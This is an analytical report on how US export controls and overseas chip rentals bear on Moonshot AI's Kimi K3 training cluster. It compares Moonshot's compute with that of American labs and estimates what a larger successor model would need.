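These dates don't matter for chips that stayed outside China and that Moonshot used remotely. US export law mainly controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a GPU over the internet receives only the results of its calculations. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau concluded that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. The Bureau reaffirmed this in 2014.

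The difference between renting and buying explains why Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, would rent chips. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to buy H100s even for a data centre in Malaysia, but a Singapore company without a Chinese parent could buy them without one and rent them to Apex. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story, describes large payments from Apex to one such supplier, Megaspeed, under an agreement to provide computing power in overseas data centres.

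This arrangement is lawful only if the supplier is buying for itself. The 2023 rules also aimed to stop intermediaries from acquiring chips on behalf of Chinese companies, and a customer that pays billions of dollars in advance can look like the real buyer. The US government takes a strict view of past arrangements in its newest rule, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about their legal status "contestable". Renting itself was legal, but a court could still find that particular chips needed a licence before they left the supplier's warehouse.

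#### Attempts to close the gap

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the government's export-control powers to cloud computing, including rented chips. As of early December, it does not appear to have become law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance in May 2026 on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The licence requirement for these subsidiaries still applies. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes it as already covering any company whose ultimate parent is in China. Chinese companies could still rent computing power after the guidance. Hess (2026) wrote on 6 November, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, that American law did not restrict cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies.

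After K3's release, the Commerce Department confirmed that it was investigating Chinese companies' access to chips, but it has published no findings. The government issued a new rule on remote access in mid-November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The rule therefore doesn't show that the Commerce Department has finished its investigation or reached a conclusion about Moonshot. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

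The November rule applies only to large rentals. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a combined TPP score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A cluster of 20,000 H100s scores about 316 million, which is 26 times the limit. To stay below it, Moonshot would have to spread the chips over at least 27 data centres that could not share work as a single system, because the rule adds up the chips in linked data centres.

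Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that ignore the deadline may face restrictions on future chip purchases. The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, with an exception for American companies. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January, so it could still change the details.

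The legal questions for Moonshot therefore depend on where Alibaba's chips are. If they are in China, the question is how they got there, and the November rule does not affect chips already there. If they are abroad, Moonshot could probably use them lawfully while it was making K3, but the data centre now needs a licence to keep providing them without risking its own future supply.

### Four possible make-ups of the cluster

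Because Alibaba denied only the supply of H200s, most of the possibilities fit its denial.

| Make-up | Legal status | Fit with Alibaba's denial |
|---|---|---|
| H800s in China | Lawful if Alibaba bought them by October 2023 | Good |
| H20s in China | Lawful if it bought them by April 2025, or later under a licence | Good |
| H200s in China | Lawful only under a licence issued since January 2026 | Contradicts it |
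| Hopper chips abroad | Renting them was generally lawful before November 2026; the original purchase may be open to challenge | Good for H100s, poor for H200s |

#### H800s bought early

Moonshot says in its technical report on Kimi K2 that it trained the model on H800s. This is the only first-hand evidence of which chips it used for any of its large training runs. Alibaba was already an investor, so the H800s may well have belonged to Alibaba, although Moonshot doesn't name their owner.

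K2's pre-training would have taken about 50 days on 2,048 H800s at 35 per cent utilisation, so it is little evidence of how many H800s Moonshot could use. Alibaba does not publish how many chips of each type it owns, and it had only about seven months to buy H800s while many other Chinese companies wanted them. It also needed chips for its own Qwen models and its other cloud customers. Although Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot, 20,000 H800s would have been a lot to set aside for a competitor.

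But about 7,000 H800s could have pre-trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, so the explanation still works even if only a third of the cluster is H800s.

#### H20s

Alibaba probably has plenty of H20s. The H20 was on sale for longer than the H800, and Reuters reported in February 2025 that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had significantly increased their orders. Two months later, the US stopped unlicensed sales of the chip. Moonshot tests its software on H20s and reportedly uses them to serve its customers.

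An H20 cluster would be much better suited to serving customers than to pre-training K3. Even in the favourable case, pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would have occupied all 20,000 chips for about four months, and Moonshot would have needed other hardware to serve its customers in the meantime. If the cluster consists only of H20s, Moonshot either pre-trained K3 on fewer tokens or used other chips for much of the work.

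#### H200s in China

The evidence for H200s comes from The Next Web's sources and the kernel tests in Moonshot's launch post. Moonshot later removed the chip's name from the post and may have done so because it considered the detail sensitive, but it could have rented the few chips it needed for those tests anywhere.

If Alibaba imported H200s under licence for Moonshot's use, the US government should have a record of it. Licence applicants must list the remote users in China who would have access to the chips (Federal Register, 2026). Moonshot would use Alibaba's machines remotely, so it should be on that list. Kratsios, who had access to government information, is not known to have mentioned licensed H200s when he accused Moonshot of using Blackwell chips. This is only weak evidence against the H200 explanation, because he had no reason to mention a lawful purchase.

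Any H200s that reached China before January 2026 would almost certainly have been smuggled. US officials suspect that smugglers took Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand, but no public evidence connects those chips to Moonshot.

#### Hopper chips in data centres abroad

Alibaba has spent heavily on foreign computing power. AsiaOne puts Apex's advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies at about $4.2 billion. Alibaba's interest in such arrangements may predate the first controls. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people with direct knowledge who said Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Megaspeed's future head months before the 2022 rules took effect.

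The largest known payments, however, were probably for Blackwell chips. Megaspeed's records include a $1.52 billion order from Apex for 440 Blackwell systems and a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems whose chips AsiaOne does not name. The 615 systems are probably Blackwell racks too, because both amounts work out at about $3.45 million per system. That is close to the roughly $3.1 million an Indonesian company paid for each of its Blackwell racks, and more than ten times the usual price of an eight-chip Hopper server.

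An older agreement is more likely to involve Hopper chips. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Nvidia was not yet shipping Blackwell systems in volume then, so any GPUs already in place under the agreement would have been Hopper chips or older ones. The agreement was still active in November 2026. But its public summary doesn't give the number or type of machines, and companies sometimes pledge equipment they haven't bought yet.

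None of these documents mentions Moonshot. AsiaOne notes that Megaspeed's records do not identify the end users of the computing power or show any hardware reaching China. Apex could have passed some of the capacity to Moonshot, but Alibaba also had good reason to use it for Qwen.

On 23 November the US put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them American technology now needs a licence, which the Bureau will normally refuse. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that US investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia put it on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025.

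The listing is weaker evidence than it may seem. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the Bureau cited a significant risk that the companies would divert chips but did not state that they had done so. Alibaba insists that Apex never diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*), and it called the listing "erroneous" and promised to use every legal avenue against it (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). If Moonshot rented Apex's chips and used them remotely while they stayed in Malaysia, Alibaba's denial could still be true.

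### Which make-up fits best

A mixture of H800s and H20s in China fits the evidence best. Alibaba could have bought both lawfully. Moonshot says it used H800s for K2, and its documents show that its engineers work with H20s. A mixture would also explain why Bloomberg's sources spoke of "Hopper" chips in general. Alibaba could then deny supplying H200s without denying the rest of the story.

Such a cluster could have trained K3. If half of the 20,000 chips were H800s and the rest H20s, the H800s alone could have pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens in about two months at 35 per cent utilisation. The H20s could have served customers during that time and later generated text for reinforcement learning.

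The main evidence against this explanation is the report that the chips were H200s, which Alibaba had an obvious interest in denying. If the report is right, the chips were more likely abroad than in China, because there was little time for licensed imports and Beijing restricted them. Alibaba would then have to be using "supply" in a narrow sense, such as selling the chips rather than renting them out.

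The odds that H800s make up a substantial part of the cluster are probably a little better than even. The most likely alternative is Hopper chips located abroad. A cluster made up only of H20s is less likely but quite possible, and a cluster of 20,000 licensed H200s in China is the least likely. These are rough judgements, and an invoice or a list of machines from Alibaba would outweigh all the evidence behind them.

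## Whether the export controls still hold Moonshot back

If Alibaba's cluster is a mixture of H800s and H20s, Moonshot trained a model close to the American frontier on chips that the controls allowed Chinese companies to buy. The controls may still have slowed Moonshot down, limited its experiments and lost it customers. How much they held it back depends on whether a company's computing power still determines how good its models can be, which K3 has put back in dispute.

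### The dispute over computing power

On 9 July 2026, a week before K3's launch, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The article is about Meta and contains no calculation for China. Their reasoning is that a frontier model takes data, talent and compute, and that a company that lacks one of them falls behind.

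Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks export controls and the hundreds of billions that American companies spend on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 came from a company of about 300 people. In her view, a shortage of chips forced Moonshot to get more out of each one, and a small lab "with taste" can greatly reduce the compute a frontier model needs. She adds that such a lab may not be able to afford to serve the model to customers.

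*Scarcity is a systems architect* goes further and describes the controls as a forced research subsidy for Chinese software. It argues that American labs, which have the largest clusters ever built, can tolerate waste that would ruin a Chinese lab. Its main example is Mooncake, the software Moonshot uses to serve its models. Mooncake shows that scarcity made Moonshot better at running models for customers, but the better evidence about training is the claimed 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency, which nobody outside Moonshot has tested.

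The best reply to Somaia is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, before K3. It starts with a company that has a tenth of its rivals' compute. Better efficiency closes that gap only if it helps this company more than its rivals, because a method that everyone adopts leaves the ratio at ten to one.

A poorer company has no obvious advantage in inventing better methods, since testing them takes compute. Richer companies also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Copying helps poorer companies, but richer ones can copy too. Moonshot publishes its designs, so Anthropic can use Kimi Delta Attention if it turns out to be better. Even a company that learned all of a rival's methods on release day would need months to train its own model.

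Distillation does help companies that are behind. Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It acknowledges that the evidence is thin.

This is a good argument that Moonshot will stay behind, but it doesn't show how far. A company can have too little compute to lead and still release a model three months after the leader that satisfies most customers. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dylan Patel, a co-author of the SemiAnalysis article, wrote after K3's launch that Moonshot's talented team and strong research made up for a lot of its deficit. He also said that Chinese companies can easily rent GPUs abroad. If Moonshot rented them on a large scale, K3 is weaker evidence of what a company can do with scarce compute.

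### K3's training run and the American ones

K3's pre-training took about 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and long inputs and reinforcement learning could raise the upper figure to almost 5 × 10²⁵. The leading American companies don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, model sizes and remarks by executives.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Reliability |
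|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculated from assumed token counts |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ (1.1 to 10 × 10²⁵) | Low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (0.5 to 2 × 10²⁶) | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Approximate |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | A guess |

The two middle Claude figures are from Epoch AI, which derived the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure from Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The Mythos figure is from a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, which says the figure "probably" applies to that model.

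K3's training run was therefore about as large as GPT-4's. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and K3 is a far better model. Grok 4 took 11 to 50 times as much compute as K3. If the guess about Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic used roughly 30 to 130 times K3's compute to train it, yet K3 came out within months of Anthropic's best public model.

These ratios support Somaia's view, but less than they seem to. American companies have also had time since GPT-4 to improve their methods, so K3's advantage over GPT-4 mostly reflects progress across the industry. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. The most useful comparison would be with an American model from 2026 that has the same ability as K3, but no reliable compute estimate exists for one.

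### How many chips the American companies have

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives better estimates of the American companies' chips. It converts each company's mix of chips into the number of H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The figures below are for December 2025. The last column is calculated from them and compares each with 20,000 H100s.

| Company | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Multiple of 20,000 |
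|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 79 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 60 |

An H800 or H200 counts as one H100 on this measure, and an H20 as about 0.15. If half of Moonshot's chips are H20s, the cluster amounts to about 11,500 H100s, and Anthropic had about 100 times as much computing power. But the American figures cover all of those companies' computing, while Moonshot may have chips outside the Alibaba cluster. If the cluster had no H20s and were only a fifth of Moonshot's supply, Anthropic would still have had 12 times as much.

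That fits an estimate by Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that he put the American advantage in compute at 10 to 100 times.

The gap has probably grown since December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, and that it later reached 1.74 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year.

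#### Chips or money

The controls explain only part of this difference, because Moonshot could not pay for a fleet like Anthropic's even if Nvidia were free to sell it one. Renting 20,000 H100s costs about $260 million to $530 million a year at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the range Epoch AI has used for H800s. Anthropic is spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

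The controls prevent Moonshot from growing quickly from a small base. Investors value the company at about $50 billion, so it could probably afford two or three times as many chips. Without the controls, it could buy Blackwells in China and would not need intermediaries or rented servers abroad.

Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. In a report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade, even if it meets its targets.

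### Most research compute goes to other work

Twenty thousand H100s, H800s or H200s could have completed K3's final training run in a few months at most. But a company also needs compute before that run to choose a design, test it at several sizes, prepare data and train models that it never releases. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included.

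The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of training the models each company released and divided it by the disclosed spending to get the share that went to those training runs. They matched each spending period to models released one quarter later, because companies pay for the compute before a model comes out.

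| Company | R&D compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure is based on an earlier estimate by Epoch AI rather than a prospectus. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, since about 40 per cent of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models from the training costs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent.

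Followers can see which ideas worked for the leaders and skip the failures, so one might expect them to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to show whether it holds in general.

In the middle case, with 30 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training and reinforcement learning take 40 to 70 days on 20,000 H100s. If this final run took a fifth of Moonshot's research compute, a share close to MiniMax's, all the research would occupy the whole cluster for about 7 to 12 months.

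| Final run's share of research compute | Time for all the research on 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|
| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 6 to 10 months |
| 20% | 7 to 12 months |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 11 to 19 months |
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 14 to 24 months |

These shares measure spending, and the same money usually buys less computation in experiments than in final runs because experiments use chips less efficiently. But a company pays for chips by the hour whether they are busy or idle, so the shares can be used to estimate how long the cluster would be occupied.

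Moonshot had one year between K2 and K3. At MiniMax's share, the research fits into that year only if little of the cluster was serving customers. At OpenAI's share, it doesn't fit at all, which would mean that Moonshot had more chips than Bloomberg's sources described, needed fewer tokens than the middle case assumes, or ran far fewer experiments than its rivals. A shortage of chips would do the most harm by limiting experiments, and outsiders would not notice because they can't see which ideas a company left untested.

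### Customers need the same chips

Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3's launch because more people wanted to use the model than it could serve. The pause is the clearest public sign of a shortage, and it fits Somaia's remark that a small lab might be able to make a frontier model but not serve it.

A model answers a customer in two steps, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyses for an earlier Kimi model. It first processes the whole input, many tokens at once, at a speed set by the chip's arithmetic speed. It then generates the answer, which depends more on memory speed. Serving software overlaps the two steps, so the arithmetic units process one customer's input while memory supplies data for another customer's answer.

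Programming agents send very long inputs. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a request has 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. K3 performs about 208 billion FLOP per token, a third of what training takes per token, so the request takes 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI compared its calculations with tests of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips and found that the chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak speed when arithmetic was the limit. At that rate, 20,000 H100s could handle about 2,400 such requests a second. If each agent receives 35 tokens a second, an answer takes 29 seconds, so the cluster could serve almost 70,000 agents at once.

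Moonshot can raise that number considerably, because an agent's input mostly repeats what it sent a moment earlier and Mooncake stores the results of processing it for reuse. But 70,000 is small for a model that ranked near the top of the world's leaderboards, and reaching it would leave no chips for research. If Moonshot used half the cluster to serve customers, the research in the 20 per cent example would take 13 to 23 months instead of 7 to 12.

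K3 is also expensive to serve for a model with public weights. Dean Ball, a strategist at Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, found that it used a lot of tokens and doubted that it was cheap to run. The prices support his doubt. The Decoder cites Artificial Analysis's finding that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Publishing the weights is one way around the shortage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that this lets Moonshot extend its influence even though it lacks the hardware to serve everyone. American hosting companies can buy all the Blackwells they can afford and run K3 on them. But when customers go to those companies, Moonshot loses revenue it could have spent on chips, so the shortage also affects its future models.

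### How far behind the Chinese models are

Before K3, estimates of the gap varied. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials took comfort in estimates of 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It found an average lag of four months since January 2026 for models with public weights, and the top-ranked models in that group are mostly Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on Artificial Analysis's index had fallen to 3.4 months by June.

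The most recent measurement is from 3 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from the day each model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the scale constant over time.

| Date | Best Chinese open-weight model | Days behind the proprietary frontier |
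|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 95 |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 |

The lag fell to about two months when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, and then grew by a day every day, as it does between releases. By early December it was almost the same as it had been after K3's release. K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. So the gap has not clearly widened or narrowed since K3.

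K3 may have changed less than the reaction to it suggested. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But *On Kimi K3* points out that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line for earlier Chinese models.

#### Why the real gap may be larger

Public benchmarks probably make Chinese models look better than they are. Before K3, *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. A company can train on tasks that resemble a public test without meaning to cheat. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

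K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in SemiAnalysis's own tests in August. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the firm's staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's products around the model are better.

American companies also finish models well before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos. If the gap was as long for Fable 5.1, which K3.1 Pro matched, Anthropic had a model of that ability about seven months before 3 December. Moonshot also releases its models some time after finishing them, though the delay is probably shorter.

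### What would tell the two views apart

A constant lag is hard for either side to explain. The American companies' compute has been growing three- or fourfold a year, and if compute decided everything, the Chinese lag should be lengthening. Cloutier and colleagues find that it has shortened. Open models took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but Kimi K2.6 took less than five to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the era of AI agents. In both cases, though, an American company made the advance and others followed. The record shows that following has become quicker, but it is weak evidence of whether a company with Moonshot's resources could lead.

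If a Chinese company opened the next such era with a new kind of ability that American companies then had to copy, that would therefore be strong evidence for Somaia's view. Both views allow for another close second place, so that result would not be strong evidence for Somaia's.

Private tests would also help show how much the compute shortage holds Moonshot back. If its next models are three months behind on public benchmarks but nine months behind on questions they could not have been trained for, the shortage is doing more harm than the public scores indicate. A shrinking gap between the two lags would mean it is doing less.

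The length of the lag over the next year is the most direct test, but only if outsiders know how many chips Moonshot has. If the lag stays at two or three months while Anthropic's compute advantage doubles, efficiency is making up the difference. If Moonshot keeps pace by renting tens of thousands of Blackwells, the same lag would support SemiAnalysis's view, because Moonshot would have needed the extra compute to keep up. If Moonshot lists its shares in Hong Kong as planned, its prospectus will probably include its spending on research compute, as those of MiniMax and Z.ai did.

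## What the search for more chips suggests about the next model

In late July, The Information reported that Moonshot, less than two weeks after launching K3, was discussing plans for a "significantly larger" successor, Kimi K4, and wanted more Blackwell chips to train it. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* attributes the report to two people with knowledge of the matter. It is not known how many parameters K4 would have, how many chips Moonshot wants or when it hopes to release the model.

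One Chinese report, 快科技's *美国越封锁中国AI越强！月之暗面被曝启动Kimi K4训练* (2026), claims that Moonshot had started training K4 by 29 July. It gives no source and also describes the model as still being planned.

Moonshot AI's only public explanation for needing more chips is about serving customers. When it paused new subscriptions on 19 July, it said it was expanding its computing capacity at full speed and would admit more subscribers as new capacity arrived. It does not appear to have said anything publicly about K4.

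### Deals and money since July

The computing deals that have come to light since then are small. The largest documented one, which Moonshot disputes, covers the 32 servers in Qingyang, with 256 Blackwell B300 chips. Stan puts the price at about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is four and a half times the going rate in the United States. If the documents are genuine, Moonshot was willing to pay that much for a few hundred chips.

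The Indonesian deal that Moonshot dropped in November was worth $150 million. For the same rental period as in Qingyang, Moonshot could have rented about 590 chips with that money at the Qingyang price, or about 2,700 at the American rate. Those 2,700 chips together are about as fast as 6,700 H100s. Hess reported in early November that Moonshot was also looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies, but no deal there is publicly known.

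Moonshot started 2026 with $1.4 billion in cash, after a $500 million funding round meant partly to expand its computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* (2026). China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that investors including China Mobile put in over $2 billion more in May, and that the company has filed confidentially for a stock listing that could raise another $3 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, expects the listing in the first quarter of 2027.

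Moonshot's income is much smaller. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's annual recurring revenue (one month's regular income multiplied by twelve) reached $300 million in June. That would barely pay a year's rent on 20,000 H100s, even at a low price, so Moonshot would need investors' money for a much larger cluster.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

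Moonshot released its next model after K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute". Post-training is the training that follows pre-training, and here it was mainly reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro therefore did not need a new pre-training run. Moonshot calls it the first model in a K3.1 series, so more models based on K3 may appear before K4.

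The extra training clearly improved the model. K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, up from K3's 55.95. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, it scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These are Moonshot's own measurements, but Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis also ranked the model second at its release, behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

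The largest gain was in hacking, which Moonshot tried to limit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model's training before publishing the weights. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but K3 had scored only 33.

Moonshot has not said how much compute "substantially larger" means. K3's reinforcement learning would have taken 9 to 36 days on 20,000 H100s, depending on how long the attempts were. Three times as much reinforcement learning would take 27 to 108 days, and only 99 days passed between the launches of K3 and K3.1 Pro. At the upper end, Moonshot would have had to start before K3's launch or use more chips than the Alibaba cluster contains, because it was also serving many new customers.

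### How much compute a larger model would take

In the middle case, pre-training K3 on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.875 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows what three and ten times that much compute would require at 35 per cent utilisation. The third column assumes that half the cluster is H20s and that Moonshot could combine both types of chip efficiently.

| Pre-training compute | Time on 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s | Time if half the chips are H20s | Full-speed Hoppers needed for a 90-day run | GB300s needed for a 90-day run |
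|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3's middle case: 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 31 days | 55 days | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| Three times: 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 94 days | 164 days | 21,000 | 8,300 |
| Ten times: 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 314 days | 545 days | 70,000 | 28,000 |

If the cluster has only full-speed Hoppers, Moonshot could triple K3's pre-training compute without new chips, though the run would occupy the whole cluster for three months. A run with ten times K3's pre-training compute would need new hardware. It would take 28,000 GB300s (almost 390 racks), or about 42,000 if utilisation were the 23 per cent implied by SK Telecom's plan for A.X K2.

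Moonshot could probably afford the tenfold run, but finding enough chips would be harder. Renting 70,000 Hoppers for 90 days would cost about $230 million to $450 million at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. If the run took a fifth of Moonshot's research compute, the total compute bill for research would be $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion, which Moonshot could afford after a successful listing.

#### Parameters and tokens

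Each compute budget allows for many models, because training compute depends on the product of active parameters and tokens. The last column below assumes that K4 uses the same share of its parameters for each token as K3, just under 4 per cent.

| Budget | Tokens | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times K3 | 90 trillion | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Three times K3 | 50 trillion | 188 billion | 5.0 trillion |
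| Three times K3 | 30 trillion | 313 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| Ten times K3 | 300 trillion | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Ten times K3 | 100 trillion | 313 billion | 8.3 trillion |
| Ten times K3 | 50 trillion | 625 billion | 16.7 trillion |

The model with 188 billion active parameters is the most plausible of these, though even the 50 trillion tokens needed to train it would be hard to find. With the tenfold budget, Moonshot would need either far more text than it is likely to have or a model that takes at least three times as much arithmetic per token as K3, which it already has trouble serving.

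K4 could also be "significantly larger" than K3 without taking more compute to pre-train. If Moonshot gave it 5 trillion parameters but kept 104 billion active, training on 30 trillion tokens would take about the same number of operations as in K3's middle case. The additional experts would mainly require more memory. Doubling both the active parameters and the training tokens would quadruple the compute.

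### What Moonshot could want the chips for

The Information's sources connect the search to training K4, so Moonshot probably wants the chips partly for a larger pre-training run. But the sources described plans in July, and nobody has since reported that Moonshot found the thousands of chips it would need in one place. Pre-training across distant sites is difficult, and the known deals would add only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

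Those deals would be much more useful for reinforcement learning, which is easier to spread over several sites. K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot increased this part of its training after K3, and the company says it has improved its system so that more compute brings "stable, predictable returns". If that is true, more chips would reliably improve its models even without a new pre-training run. The Chinese company MiniMax has used reinforcement learning on a similar scale. Its *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes a system for training models with 3 trillion parameters on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips, half as many as Moonshot reportedly gets from Alibaba.

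#### Speed and experiments

Moonshot may also want to finish sooner, though none of the reports about the search mention a deadline. Adding about 8,000 GB300s to 20,000 full-speed Hoppers would cut the threefold run from 94 days to about 47, if the two groups could work together efficiently. The GB300s could also do the whole run alone in about three months, leaving the Hoppers free for other work.

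Experiments are a stronger reason to want more chips. If the threefold pre-training run took a fifth of Moonshot's research compute, all the research would take 20,000 H100s about 470 days. Even a moderately larger K4 would then need more chips, unless Moonshot ran fewer experiments relative to the final run or waited longer.

Moonshot may also want to redesign the 24 layers in K3 that compare each token with every earlier one. These layers use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record of each token. When a programming agent adds a long file or test result to an already long text, the system can either unpack the old records, which takes a lot of memory, or work with them in compressed form, which Chen and colleagues calculate takes up to 3.4 times as much arithmetic per token.

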